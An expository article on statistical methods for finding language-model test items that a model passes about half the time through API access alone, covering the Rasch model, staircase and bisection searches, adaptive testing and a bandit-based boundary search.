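# Finding hard test items for a language model through its API alone

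## Hard items, pass rates and what an API reveals

Companies that sell access to language models mostly keep the models on their own machines. Customers and outside testers reach them through an API (application programming interface), which takes in prompts and sends back replies. Testers often have little use for prompts that the model handles easily, so they look for difficult ones. Automatic methods for finding these borrow from psychological testing, the mathematics of gambling machines and simulated evolution.

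Suppose a tester asks a model for a short essay about renewable energy that contains the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and every reply complies. The tester then also requires exactly three paragraphs and no word longer than eight letters, and about half of the replies meet all three constraints. When the tester adds five more constraints, no reply meets all eight.

These proportions are invented, but measured ones fall in much the same way. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, sent 15 models prompts with one to twelve constraints that a program can check. With one constraint, 70.7% of replies passed. With eight, only 5.7% met all eight, although the models met about 41% of the individual constraints. Twelve of the 15 models had fallen below a 50% pass rate by the third constraint, and GPT-5.5, the strongest, did so at the seventh.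 Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the probabilities roughly multiply. A model that meets any one constraint 80% of the time would meet three together about 51% of the time and eight about 17%. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports a similar decline, from 33.4% to 20.5% to 12.5% with one, two and three constraints, while the rate for individual constraints stayed flat. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) had found the same trend earlier.

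The essay prompt and the rule that decides whether a reply passes together make up one *item*. The *target model* is the model under test, which the tester can reach only by sending prompts and reading replies. A *trial* is one reply sampled from a model on one item and marked pass or fail by a *judge*, which is either a short program or a second language model. The *pass rate* is the share of trials on an item that pass. A *boundary item* is one the target model passes about half the time, such as the three-constraint essay. Adding or dropping a constraint produces a new item with its own pass rate.

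### Pass probability and its standard error

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it normally draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can lead to a long opening paragraph in the essay and later to a fourth paragraph that breaks the rule. The same prompt therefore produces some replies that pass and some that fail. The probability of a pass stays fixed as long as the model and its settings don't change.

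Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn, controls how much the replies vary. At temperature 0 the software should always pick the most likely token, but repeated replies may still differ. According to an unsigned developer guide, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has said that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

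The pass rate only estimates the pass probability. If that probability is p and the N trials are independent, the pass rate scatters around p with a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 − p)/N).

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) present a method of searching for boundary items in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* and run 40 trials for each model-item pair. At p = 0.5 and N = 40, the standard error is sqrt(0.25/40), or about 0.079. A tester who sees 20 passes in 40 trials can therefore place the true probability only between roughly 0.34 and 0.66 (two standard errors either way). Halving the error takes four times as many trials.

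The formula accounts only for sampling noise. If a judge wrongly fails every essay that contains a hyphen, more trials will repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues use language models as judges in three of their four test categories, and they concede that repetition reduces sampling noise but not any systematic bias in the judge.

An average over many prompts also doesn't show how often the model passes each one. Vasileva's main figures use one reply per prompt, so a score of 50% at three constraints might mean that the model passes each prompt half of the time, or that it always passes half of the prompts and always fails the rest. In the second case, the set contains no boundary items. A further experiment, in which three models got five attempts at each prompt, suggests that the results lie some way toward the second case. If the attempts had been independent, the peak rise in the success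 rate would have been 51 to 54 percentage points. The actual peak rise was 22 to 24 points, even though the five texts almost always differed from one another, so the models were largely repeating their failures in new words. A tester therefore cannot rely on any particular number of constraints to produce a boundary item, and needs to run repeated trials on each candidate.

### The Rasch model and the information in one trial

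A pass rate of 50% may come from a weak model on an easy item or from a strong model on a hard one. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, separates the two. It is a formula in which the pass probability depends only on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the pass probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when ability is one logit (the unit of the scale) above difficulty, to 0.88 at two logits and to 0.95 at three. Only the difference matters, so the scale's zero point is set by convention. Estimating ability and difficulty requires results from several models. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, fitted the formula to the recorded answers of up to 5,000 models, while Wang and colleagues used nine models and repeated trials. Trials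 on the target model alone can show that an item lies at that model's boundary, but placing the item on a scale shared with other models requires a reference panel, a fixed set of other models whose results supply the difficulties.

One number for ability cannot describe a model that is good at counting paragraphs but bad at avoiding forbidden letters. The formula also lets the pass probability fall to zero on hard items, although a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the usual fix for multiple-choice tests, an extra parameter for guessing. The fit is also sometimes poor. Wang and colleagues searched for harmful requests that one small model, a Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refused about half the time, but the fitted formula predicted an average pass probability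 of 0.83 on the requests they found. For most of the other models, the predictions were much closer to 0.5.

Where the formula does hold, it settles which items are worth a trial. Fisher information measures how sharply an observation bears on an unknown quantity, in this case the ability of the target model, given an item whose difficulty the tester already knows. Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The log-likelihood of one trial is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to ability simplifies to y − p. Fisher information is the variance of that derivative, which is

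p(1 − p).

Each trial gives p(1 − p) units of information, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, less than a fifth as much. Information adds up over independent trials, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. Forty trials at p = 0.5 give a total of 10 and a standard error of 0.32 logits. Reaching the same precision at p = 0.95 takes about 210 trials.

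A pass rate near 0.5 gives a more precise estimate of ability than one near 0.95, even though the pass rate itself is noisiest at 0.5. With 40 trials, its standard error is 0.079 at 0.5 and 0.034 at 0.95. But the pass probability changes by about 0.25 per logit of ability near 0.5 and by less than 0.05 near 0.95, so the larger error in the pass rate translates into a smaller error in ability. Adaptive tests use this by choosing each item based on earlier replies.

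A fixed benchmark gives every model the same items, so it becomes worse at telling models apart as they improve. Suppose that all its items have difficulty 0. Models with abilities 0 and 1 score 50% and 73%. Models with abilities 4 and 5 are just as far apart in ability, but they score 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference that a few marking errors could hide. This crowding near 100% is called the ceiling effect, and the same crowding near 0% is the floor effect. Wang and colleagues illustrate the ceiling effect with scores from the leaderboard site BenchLM.ai. Claude Opus and Qwen Plus score 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but their scores differ by more than 20 points on the harder SuperGPQA. SuperGPQA also covers a different range of subjects, spanning 285 disciplines, which may explain part of that gap.

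Running the same items more often doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues place a benchmark's items on a difficulty axis from 0 to 1 and prove that if a model improves only in a range where the benchmark has no items, no statistical test can reliably detect the improvement, however often the tester repeats the items. This is a worst case, because under the Rasch formula a gain in ability raises the pass probability on every item, which would leave some trace, though it might be faint. In practice, gaps and uneven spreads are common. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread.

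### What the API gives and withholds

A tester with the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) could compute gradients, which show how a small change in the prompt would alter the probability of a given reply, and use them to search for a prompt that the model fails. A commercial model's API provides only replies, a few settings and, in some cases, token probabilities, which are the probabilities that the model assigned to each token in the reply and to some of the alternatives. When the model answers a multiple-choice question immediately with a single letter, token probabilities show the pass probability in one query, where estimating it from replies alone would take dozens of trials. They help little with an essay, because the pass probability is then a sum over an astronomical number of possible essays.

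Several current models no longer offer token probabilities or control of temperature. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests can include temperature, top_p (which restricts the draw to the likelier tokens) and token probabilities only when the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it replies, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a tester who chooses it is testing the model without its reasoning. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature and the related sampling settings as no longer supported, and OpenRouter gives the same notice for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic allowed either temperature or top_p, but not both in one request.

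An API may ignore an unsupported setting or reject it, depending on the route. OpenRouter ignores it, so a script that requests temperature 0 runs at the provider's default without an error. Anthropic's own API returns an error, according to the unsigned guide to Opus 4.7. Published results can also list a temperature that wasn't used. Vasileva gives temperature 0 as the setting for all 15 models but elsewhere reports that GPT-5.5 rejects the temperature parameter, so that model's replies presumably came from the provider's default sampling.

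A pass probability is still a meaningful idea, but its value depends on the provider's choices and on whatever settings remain available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max". An item that the model passes half the time at "low" may be trivial at "max", so a careful tester will treat the two levels as two target models.

Providers often hold back the reasoning text as well. OpenAI's API reference lists a generated summary among the reasoning options. A user's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 hides its thinking unless the developer asks for a summary, though a forum post is weak evidence. Without the reasoning text, a tester who gets back an essay with four paragraphs can't tell whether the model overlooked the rule or miscounted.

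The model behind an API may also change during a search without any change in its name. Anthropic put a date into the identifier claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, whereas OpenAI calls the default version of GPT-6 Astra simply gpt-6-astra. The model behind an undated name may stay the same, but the tester has to check by other means, such as running some items at the start of the search and again at the end. One item will rarely be enough, because even with 40 trials on each occasion, a fall in the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.3 is less than two standard errors of the difference. A retest may also become impossible once a host retires the model. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page says this will happen no sooner than 8 September 2027 on Bedrock, its model-hosting service.

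### Three aims behind the word "hard"

A tester who asks for hard items may want to measure the target model, expose its failures, or make existing items harder. A search built for one of these purposes can do badly at the others.

For measurement, the tester wants items that the model passes half the time, because these carry the most Fisher information. Each of these boundary items also comes with proof that a passing reply exists, provided the judge is right.

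Items that the model always fails come with no such proof. A tester learns little from them about exactly where the model's ability lies, but needs them to find out, before the model goes into use, which requests it cannot handle. That the model always fails an item is a conjecture, since a model with a true pass probability of 7% has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing 40 trials in a row. The item may also be at fault. Vasileva deliberately included 444 impossible prompts, some of which banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone", and no model passed any of them. Such faults also occur by accident. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, Cui and colleagues found wrong reference answers for only about 1% of the questions they tested on, but these included some of the questions with the highest difficulties. A search that rewards only failure will collect faulty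 items like these.

Testing whether a rewrite has made an item harder requires comparing the new item with the old one. A rewrite that lowers the pass rate from 0.98 to 0.80 has succeeded, even though the new item is neither a boundary item nor a failure. Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove a feature they suspected of causing difficulty, and the measured difficulty shifted in the expected direction. Sun and colleagues rewrote items to reach chosen difficulties and fill gaps in existing benchmarks; three new items per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. In both cases the rewritten question must still have a correct answer that the judge recognises, because spoiling a question also lowers its pass rate.

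## The case for halving the interval: bisection, staircases and adaptive tests

Advocates of ordered search think a tester who looks for boundary items by running repeated trials on randomly picked prompts wastes most of those trials. If the tester can rank the items from easy to hard, each reply suggests whether the boundary lies among easier or harder items, and the next item should be a step in that direction.

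Researchers in psychoacoustics, the experimental study of hearing, wanted to know how loud a tone must be for a listener to detect it half the time. The conventional procedure played each of a fixed set of loudness levels many times, so a large share of the trials fell far from this threshold. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes adaptive procedures that use each reply to choose the next level. They assume only that the chance of a positive reply rises steadily with loudness. The rise may follow any formula, and the threshold may even drift slowly during the test. The procedures therefore suit a tester who knows little about the model behind an API.

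The number of simultaneous instructions is a natural scale of difficulty for language models. *When Instructions Multiply* gives each writing task one to ten instructions and each programming task one to six style rules, while keeping the task itself the same. Using only the instruction count, a logistic curve, which has the same S shape as the Rasch formula, predicted to within about 2 percentage points on average the share of replies that would follow all ten writing instructions. A curve fitted only to prompts with up to five instructions missed by 15 points. As advocates of ordered search would expect, results far from the level of interest predicted it poorly.

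### Bisection with and without noise

Suppose a tester has 1,024 items ordered from easiest to hardest, and the model always passes the items below some threshold and always fails the rest. The threshold is the first item that the model fails. It is item 700, but the tester knows only that it is one of the 1,024. Trying the items in order would take 700 trials. Bisection takes 10, because each trial halves the number of candidates and 2^10 = 1,024. The model passes item 512, so the threshold lies between 513 and 1,024. It fails item 768, which leaves 513 to 768, and passes item 640, which leaves 641 to 768. Seven more trials, at items 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, leave only item 700.

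A real model's replies vary, so the threshold becomes the first item with a pass probability below one half. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of passing item 512 but happens to fail it. Bisection then discards items 513 to 1,024, which include the threshold. All the remaining trials use items below 512, which the model nearly always passes, so the search moves back up and ends at 512 with no sign of the error.

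Even if each reply had a 90% chance of pointing the right way, all ten would do so in only about 35% of searches. Running three trials on each item and taking the majority raises this to about 75% but triples the number of API calls. Repetition helps least near the threshold, where each reply is close to random and a majority of three is hardly more reliable than a single reply.

### Staircases

A staircase avoids the irreversible mistake by never ruling anything out. In its simplest form, the tester moves one level harder after a pass and one level easier after a fail. With the essay on renewable energy, the level could be the number of constraints, which the tester adds in a fixed order. One such search might run as follows:

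| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Result | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The direction reverses six times, at 3, 2, 4, 2, 4 and 3 constraints. The average of these levels, 3, is the estimate of the threshold. Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight reversals. An unlucky reply has little effect, because it moves the walk only one level the wrong way and the next few replies bring it back.

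The walk settles where a step in either direction is equally likely. If the tester takes a step after every reply, the walk moves towards harder levels where passes outnumber fails and back towards easier ones where fails outnumber passes, so it settles at a pass probability of 0.5. If the tester instead moves to a harder level only after three passes in a row, and to an easier one after any fail, the chance of a harder step is p³, where p is the pass probability. Setting p³ = 0.5 gives p = 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.79. Requiring two passes in a row gives about 0.71.

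Levitt's table of rules also includes the mirror images, which suit a tester who wants items that the model usually fails. If the tester moves to an easier level only after two fails in a row, and to a harder one after any pass, the procedure settles at a pass rate of 0.29. Requiring four fails in a row lowers that rate to 0.16.

The first step should be large. According to Levitt, an initial step of twice the best size makes the search 25% less efficient, but with a step of half the best size the search loses nearly all its efficiency, because it uses up its trials getting to the threshold. The tester can then shorten the steps. In simulations where the experimenter roughly knew the threshold at the start, halving the step only once, after the third run of steps in one direction, did nearly as well as shortening it at every trial.

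Steffener, Habeck and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Difficulty in a Verbal Recognition-based Memory Task*, applied the three-pass rule to 26 young adults. They studied between one and nine letters for 2.5 seconds, then judged whether a given letter had been among them. The staircase ran for up to seven minutes or 20 reversals, and the participants' thresholds averaged 7.19 letters, ranging from 4.62 to 8.44. When they later did the same task at their own thresholds in a brain scanner, they answered correctly 83% of the time, close to the 79% at which the rule should settle. Individual accuracies varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

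With a language model, a staircase may find the right level without finding a boundary item. If the tester uses a new essay topic for every trial, the result is an average over many prompts, none of which need be a boundary item. Keeping the topic fixed avoids this, but the pass probability may then jump from 0.9 at three constraints to 0.1 at four. The staircase will alternate between the two and give an estimate of about 3.5, although neither item is at the boundary. Levitt notes that sharp jumps can cause trouble but considers them uncommon in psychoacoustics, where loudness varies continuously. Constraints come in whole numbers, so the tester may need a finer adjustment, such as changing the longest permitted word from eight letters to seven.

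### Probabilistic bisection

A staircase that moves in small steps takes a long time to cross a scale of 1,024 items. Probabilistic bisection keeps the long jumps of ordinary bisection, but it assigns a probability to every possible position of the threshold and never discards any. Horstein proposed the method in 1963 for sending messages over a noisy channel. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson, in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding*, use it to find where a function changes sign when every measurement is noisy. For a tester, the function is the pass probability minus one half.

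The tester starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 positions and assumes that each reply points the right way with some fixed probability r, say 0.8. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Try the item at the median of the current distribution, so that the threshold is equally likely to lie on either side.
2. After a pass, multiply the probability of every position above that item by r and the probability of every other position by 1 − r. After a fail, do the reverse.
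3. Divide all the probabilities by their total, so that they again add up to 1.

After a pass, the total in the last step is r(1 − F) + (1 − r)F, where F is the probability that the threshold lies at or below the item just tried. At the median, F and the total are both 0.5. With r = 0.8, the probability on the favoured side is therefore multiplied by 1.6 and the probability on the other side by 0.4.

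In the earlier example, the model unluckily fails item 512 although its threshold is item 700. The probability that the threshold lies above 512 drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the median moves to item 320. The model passes item 320, which raises that probability to 0.32 and moves the median to item 440. A pass there raises it to 0.51, and the next trial is at item 524. Two passes have therefore returned the search to the upper half, which plain bisection could never do after the fail.

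*Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) proves that the tester need not plan ahead. It measures uncertainty about the target by the entropy of its distribution, and shows that any policy that achieves the largest expected reduction in entropy at each question is also optimal over the whole series. According to *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals*, asking at the median is the best single step when errors are equally likely in both directions.

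The weak point is the assumption that r is fixed. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) calls this assumption problematic, and for a language model it is false. A reply to item 100 may be right 99% of the time and a reply to item 699 only 51% of the time. A tester who keeps using 0.8 near the threshold will treat nearly random replies as good evidence and may become confident in the wrong item.

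*Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) replaces the fixed value with one that depends on the distance from the threshold. The Rasch formula could supply this value, but the tester would need to know how far apart the items are in difficulty as well as their order.

### Computerized adaptive testing

Adaptive tests in education get those distances from earlier test-takers. The designers give a large bank of items to many people, fit a formula such as the Rasch model to the results, and then hold the estimated difficulties fixed. For language models, the earlier test-takers are other models. The items don't have to be variants of one prompt, because the results place even unrelated questions on the same scale. The test then proceeds in a loop:

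1. Start with an ability estimate in the middle of the scale.
2. Choose the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Send it to the target model and mark the reply.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the replies so far.
5. Stop when the standard error of the estimate falls below a set limit, or when the budget runs out; otherwise choose another item.

Under the Rasch model, the most informative item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. A pass therefore leads to a harder item and a fail to an easier one, as in a staircase, but the steps become smaller as evidence accumulates.

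Many of these tests add a discrimination parameter, a, which controls how steeply an item's pass probability rises with ability. With ability θ and difficulty b, the two-parameter formula is

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

and one trial gives a²P(1 − P) units of information. At the same pass probability, an item with a discrimination of 2 is worth four items with a discrimination of 1. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this selection rule to safety benchmarks.

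Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They tested their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six other models at 61 to 94 training checkpoints each. They compared it with random sets of items, scored either by plain accuracy or by the same kind of ability estimate. The comparison uses two measures, and lower is better on both. Rank distance is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that targets the same ability. Variation is how much the scores jump from one checkpoint to the next.

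| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Choosing items adaptively helps most when the test is short. With 500 items it hardly affects the rank distance, but it still cuts the variation by more than half. It also selects fewer mislabelled questions. In samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, random selection picked an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions and Fluid Benchmarking picked 0.01. Strong models are no more likely than weak ones to choose an answer wrongly marked as correct, so these questions tend to have low discrimination and carry little information. When Hofmann and colleagues ended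 the test once the standard error was small enough, one model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a larger system built from the results of more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. Its formula has a third parameter for lucky guesses. After the first item, ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative ones, so that the test doesn't include too many questions of one type. It stops once the standard error falls to a chosen limit, but never before 30 items or after 500.

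With a limit of 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. The average error with 100 random items was 0.240. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ATLAS used 48 items and had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.103 for 100 random items. The improvement was smaller on the reasoning benchmark WinoGrande, where ATLAS used 70 items and had an error of 0.155, compared with 0.167 for 100 random items.

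The standard errors look too small, however. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average size would be about 0.08. The average error on HellaSwag and WinoGrande was nearly twice that, so the stopping rule probably ends many tests too soon. The whole-bank estimates also use the same item difficulties as the short tests, so comparing the two cannot reveal mistakes in the difficulties. When Li and colleagues converted the TruthfulQA abilities into percentages of correct answers, ATLAS was off by 2.3 points and the 100 random items by 2.1. By that measure, ATLAS used about half as many items but was no more accurate.

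Both systems measure ability, and any boundary items they find are a by-product. The later items in a test should lie near the target model's boundary, but the model answers each of them only once. A predicted pass probability of 0.5 may also just mean that models of similar ability are split on the question, while the target always gets it right. A tester who wants boundary items can treat the later items as candidates and run each one repeatedly.

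### When difficulty is out of order

Adding a constraint doesn't always make an essay harder. A request to number the paragraphs, for instance, may help the model write exactly three. Suppose the pass probability is 0.9 with one constraint, 0.4 with two, 0.8 with three and 0.2 with four. In the long run, a staircase will run most of its trials at three and four constraints, although the item with two is closest to the boundary. Its estimate is also a misleading measure of how many constraints the model can handle, because it doesn't show that the model fails more often than not with two.

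*When Instructions Multiply* reports such reversals in FollowBench, an earlier benchmark with five levels of instructions, where scores were sometimes better at a higher level than at a lower one. The relevant part of FollowBench has only 17 prompts per level and uses a language model as the judge, so the reversals may be noise. A model judge can also mislead a search when the items are correctly ordered by difficulty. On prompts with five instructions, GPT-4o as a judge passed 81.5% of replies, while a rule-based program passed only 57.4%. A staircase that relied on GPT-4o's judgments would settle on items that are too hard.

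Testing instructions one at a time doesn't reliably show how to rank their combinations by difficulty. With only a limit on the number of characters per line of code, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had success rates of 99% and 97%. When five other style rules were added, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Across six models, multiplying the success rates for single instructions gave estimates for ten combined writing instructions that were off by an average of 34 percentage points. The difficult rules also varied by model. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 had extremely low success rates on indentation, so one ranking of the style rules is unlikely to fit every model.

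A tester also can't safely rely on a language model to rank the items by reading them. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used 1,443 questions from a college admission test of reading and writing, each labeled easy, medium or hard. They measured how well the models' ratings agreed with the labels using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578, the highest of the models that worked from instructions alone. ConvBERT, an older type of language model that they trained on the task, reached 0.625. The more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The labels reflect difficulty for humans, so the study doesn't directly show how well models predict each other's failures, but it gives little reason to rely on their guesses.

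Adaptive testing answers this objection well because it bases difficulty on results rather than anyone's judgement. If models fail a short, innocent-looking question more often than a long, complicated one, the short question counts as harder. But someone has to collect those results first. Wang and colleagues, in their work on boundary items, object that existing adaptive tests need a ready-made item bank or a large body of earlier results. Neither may be available for a newer kind of test, such as a test of whether a model sticks to a correct answer when a user keeps disputing it.

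Their own solution is to build the bank from repeated trials on their panel of nine models. They keep an item if at least one of the nine passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, and fix its difficulty. These items, which they call anchor items, form the bank for an adaptive test. This takes far fewer models than the 102 used for Fluid Benchmarking, but many more trials per item.

A measured order of difficulty is least useful at the hard end of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items which none of the 102 models answered correctly all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these items, which the test cannot rank. ATLAS filters out items whose results hardly vary, including any that every model failed. Ability estimates are also less accurate for newer models, even on items within the bank. Li and colleagues estimated the difficulties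 of a set of science questions from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. The average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. A tester whose model is stronger than the whole panel will therefore run out of useful items and have to create new ones. Wang and colleagues do this with a search that raises or lowers the number of added difficulties, much as a staircase would.

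## The case for bandit search at a 50% pass rate

A tester who creates new items can't know in advance how hard they will be, so Wang and colleagues use the target model's replies to guide the search. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, starts with an adaptive test on the anchor items. If the ability estimate stays more than half a logit outside the reference panel's range, a second stage builds new items at the target's boundary.

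Proponents of bandit search want evaluation to concentrate on items with a pass rate near 0.5, because these boundary items carry the most information about a model's ability. They object to searches for outright failures because the results tend to be specific to one target model and hard to place on a shared scale.

Wang and colleagues build each item from a plain request and up to three "skills", their term for operations that make it harder. The items fall into four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look suspicious, following constraints, and sticking to a correct answer under pressure. In the constraint category, a plain request might ask for an essay, and each skill adds a constraint that a program can check, such as a length of 80 to 120 words or the inclusion of two given keywords.

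This category has 823 plain requests and 83 types of constraint. There are 91,881 ways to choose three types, so there are more than 75 million combinations of a request with three constraints, minus those in which the constraints conflict. Each combination also has many versions, with different keywords and word limits. Nobody has ranked these items by difficulty or collected other models' results on them, which rules out bisection and adaptive testing. A bandit search can still work because it learns from its own tries which ingredients tend to produce boundary items.

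A program writes the constraint items by filling in one of six templates. The wording of each constraint comes from the same code that later checks the replies, so the prompt and the judge use the same definition. These checks are easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues first wrote their own checks for 25 of the constraint types, and comparing them with the original code revealed three bugs, one of them in how paragraphs were separated.

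### Bandits and the three-option problem

A bandit algorithm is a rule for dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown payout rates. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler who faces several machines has to divide tries between the one that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better. For a tester, the machines could be writing requests, and a payout could be a boundary item.

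*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a choice among three options. Option A has paid out in 600 of 1,000 tries, option B in 400 of 1,000 and option C in 2 of 5. A player who always takes the option with the best average will stay with A indefinitely. But C has had only five tries and might really pay out 70% of the time. Occasionally picking an option at random would eventually reveal this, but it would give B as many extra tries as C, although B has almost no chance of being the best.

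Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, keeps a probability distribution over the success rate of each option. Each turn, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. The usual choice of distribution is the beta, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The distribution narrows as a + b grows. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

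If every option starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all payout rates as equally likely, C's record updates this to Beta(3, 4). That distribution is still wide, so about 18% of its draws exceed 0.6, while the draws for A stay close to 0.6. Thompson sampling therefore plays A with probability of about 0.82, C with about 0.18 and B almost never. These are also the probabilities that each option is the best, given the results so far. If C keeps paying 40% of the time, its distribution narrows and the algorithm gradually drops it.

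The upper-confidence-bound rule involves no random draws. It gives each option a score equal to its average payout plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the option with the highest score. In a common version, the bonus is

sqrt(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of tries and n is the number for that option. After 2,005 tries, the scores are 0.72 for A, 0.52 for B and 2.14 for C, so the rule plays C. If C continues to pay 40% of the time, the rule will keep playing it until C has had about 146 tries, and only then return to A. Wang and colleagues use Thompson sampling. Their settings include the upper-confidence-bound rule as an alternative way to choose skills, but they report no results for it.

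### One round of Skill-Guided Boundary Search

Skill-Guided Boundary Search, the search algorithm of Wang and colleagues, makes three linked choices: which request to use, how many constraints to add, and which ones. Every request and every constraint starts with a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution, which has a mean of 0.3. The options of adding zero, one, two or three constraints start with scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0. The algorithm converts these scores to probabilities with a softmax, so the initial probability of adding no constraints is 0.87.

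Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw a value from the beta distribution of every request, and take the request with the highest value.
2. Draw the number of constraints, k, after discarding the least likely numbers.
3. Draw a value from the beta distribution of every constraint, and take the k highest that are compatible with one another. If repeated attempts yield no compatible set, lower the score for k by 1 and draw a new number.
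4. Combine the request and the constraints into an item. If the search has already tried this combination, skip the round.
5. Run 14 trials on the target model. If the result is too lopsided, reject the item; otherwise run 26 more.
6. Calculate the reward. A rejected item earns 0. Any other item earns r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is its pass rate over all 40 trials.
7. Save the item as a boundary item if p lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
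8. Add r to the request's a and 1 − r to its b, and credit each of the k constraints with r/k.
9. Adjust the scores for the number of constraints.
10. Stop after finding 50 boundary items, after 200 rounds without a new one, or after 1,000 rounds in all. Otherwise start another round.

Wang and colleagues describe the cut-off in step 5 in two ways. In one, the search rejects an item only if all 14 replies pass or all 14 fail. In the other, it rejects any item whose pass rate falls outside a range, normally 0.3 to 0.7. The band in step 7 is wider in the other three categories, from 0.4 to 0.6.

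Step 9 works somewhat like a staircase. If the search rejects an item as too easy, the score for one more constraint rises by 0.1. If it rejects an item as too hard, the score for one fewer constraint rises by 0.1. In both cases, the score for the number of constraints just used falls by 0.05 divided by how many times the search has used that number. An item that completes all 40 trials but misses the band adds 0.1 to the score for its own number of constraints, and a boundary item adds 1. Since the scores are exponents, adding 1 multiplies the odds of choosing that number by about 2.7, while adding 0.1 multiplies them by about 1.1.

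Skill-Guided Boundary Search changes the request from round to round, as a staircase does when every trial has a new essay topic, but it saves only items that have each had 40 trials. It uses the number of constraints to bring candidates into roughly the right range, then uses their trial results to choose which ones to keep.

The search starts slowly. The target presumably passes every request that has no constraints, because the judge has nothing to check. If so, the search needs about 28 of these passes before it is as likely to choose one constraint as none.

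### The reward for a 50% pass rate

The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 and falls linearly to 0 at pass rates of 0 and 1. Fisher information, p(1 − p), also peaks at 0.5 but is much flatter near its peak. At a pass rate of 0.25, an item provides 75% of the maximum information, but its reward is only 0.5. The reward therefore pushes the search closer to a pass rate of 0.5 than measurement alone would require.

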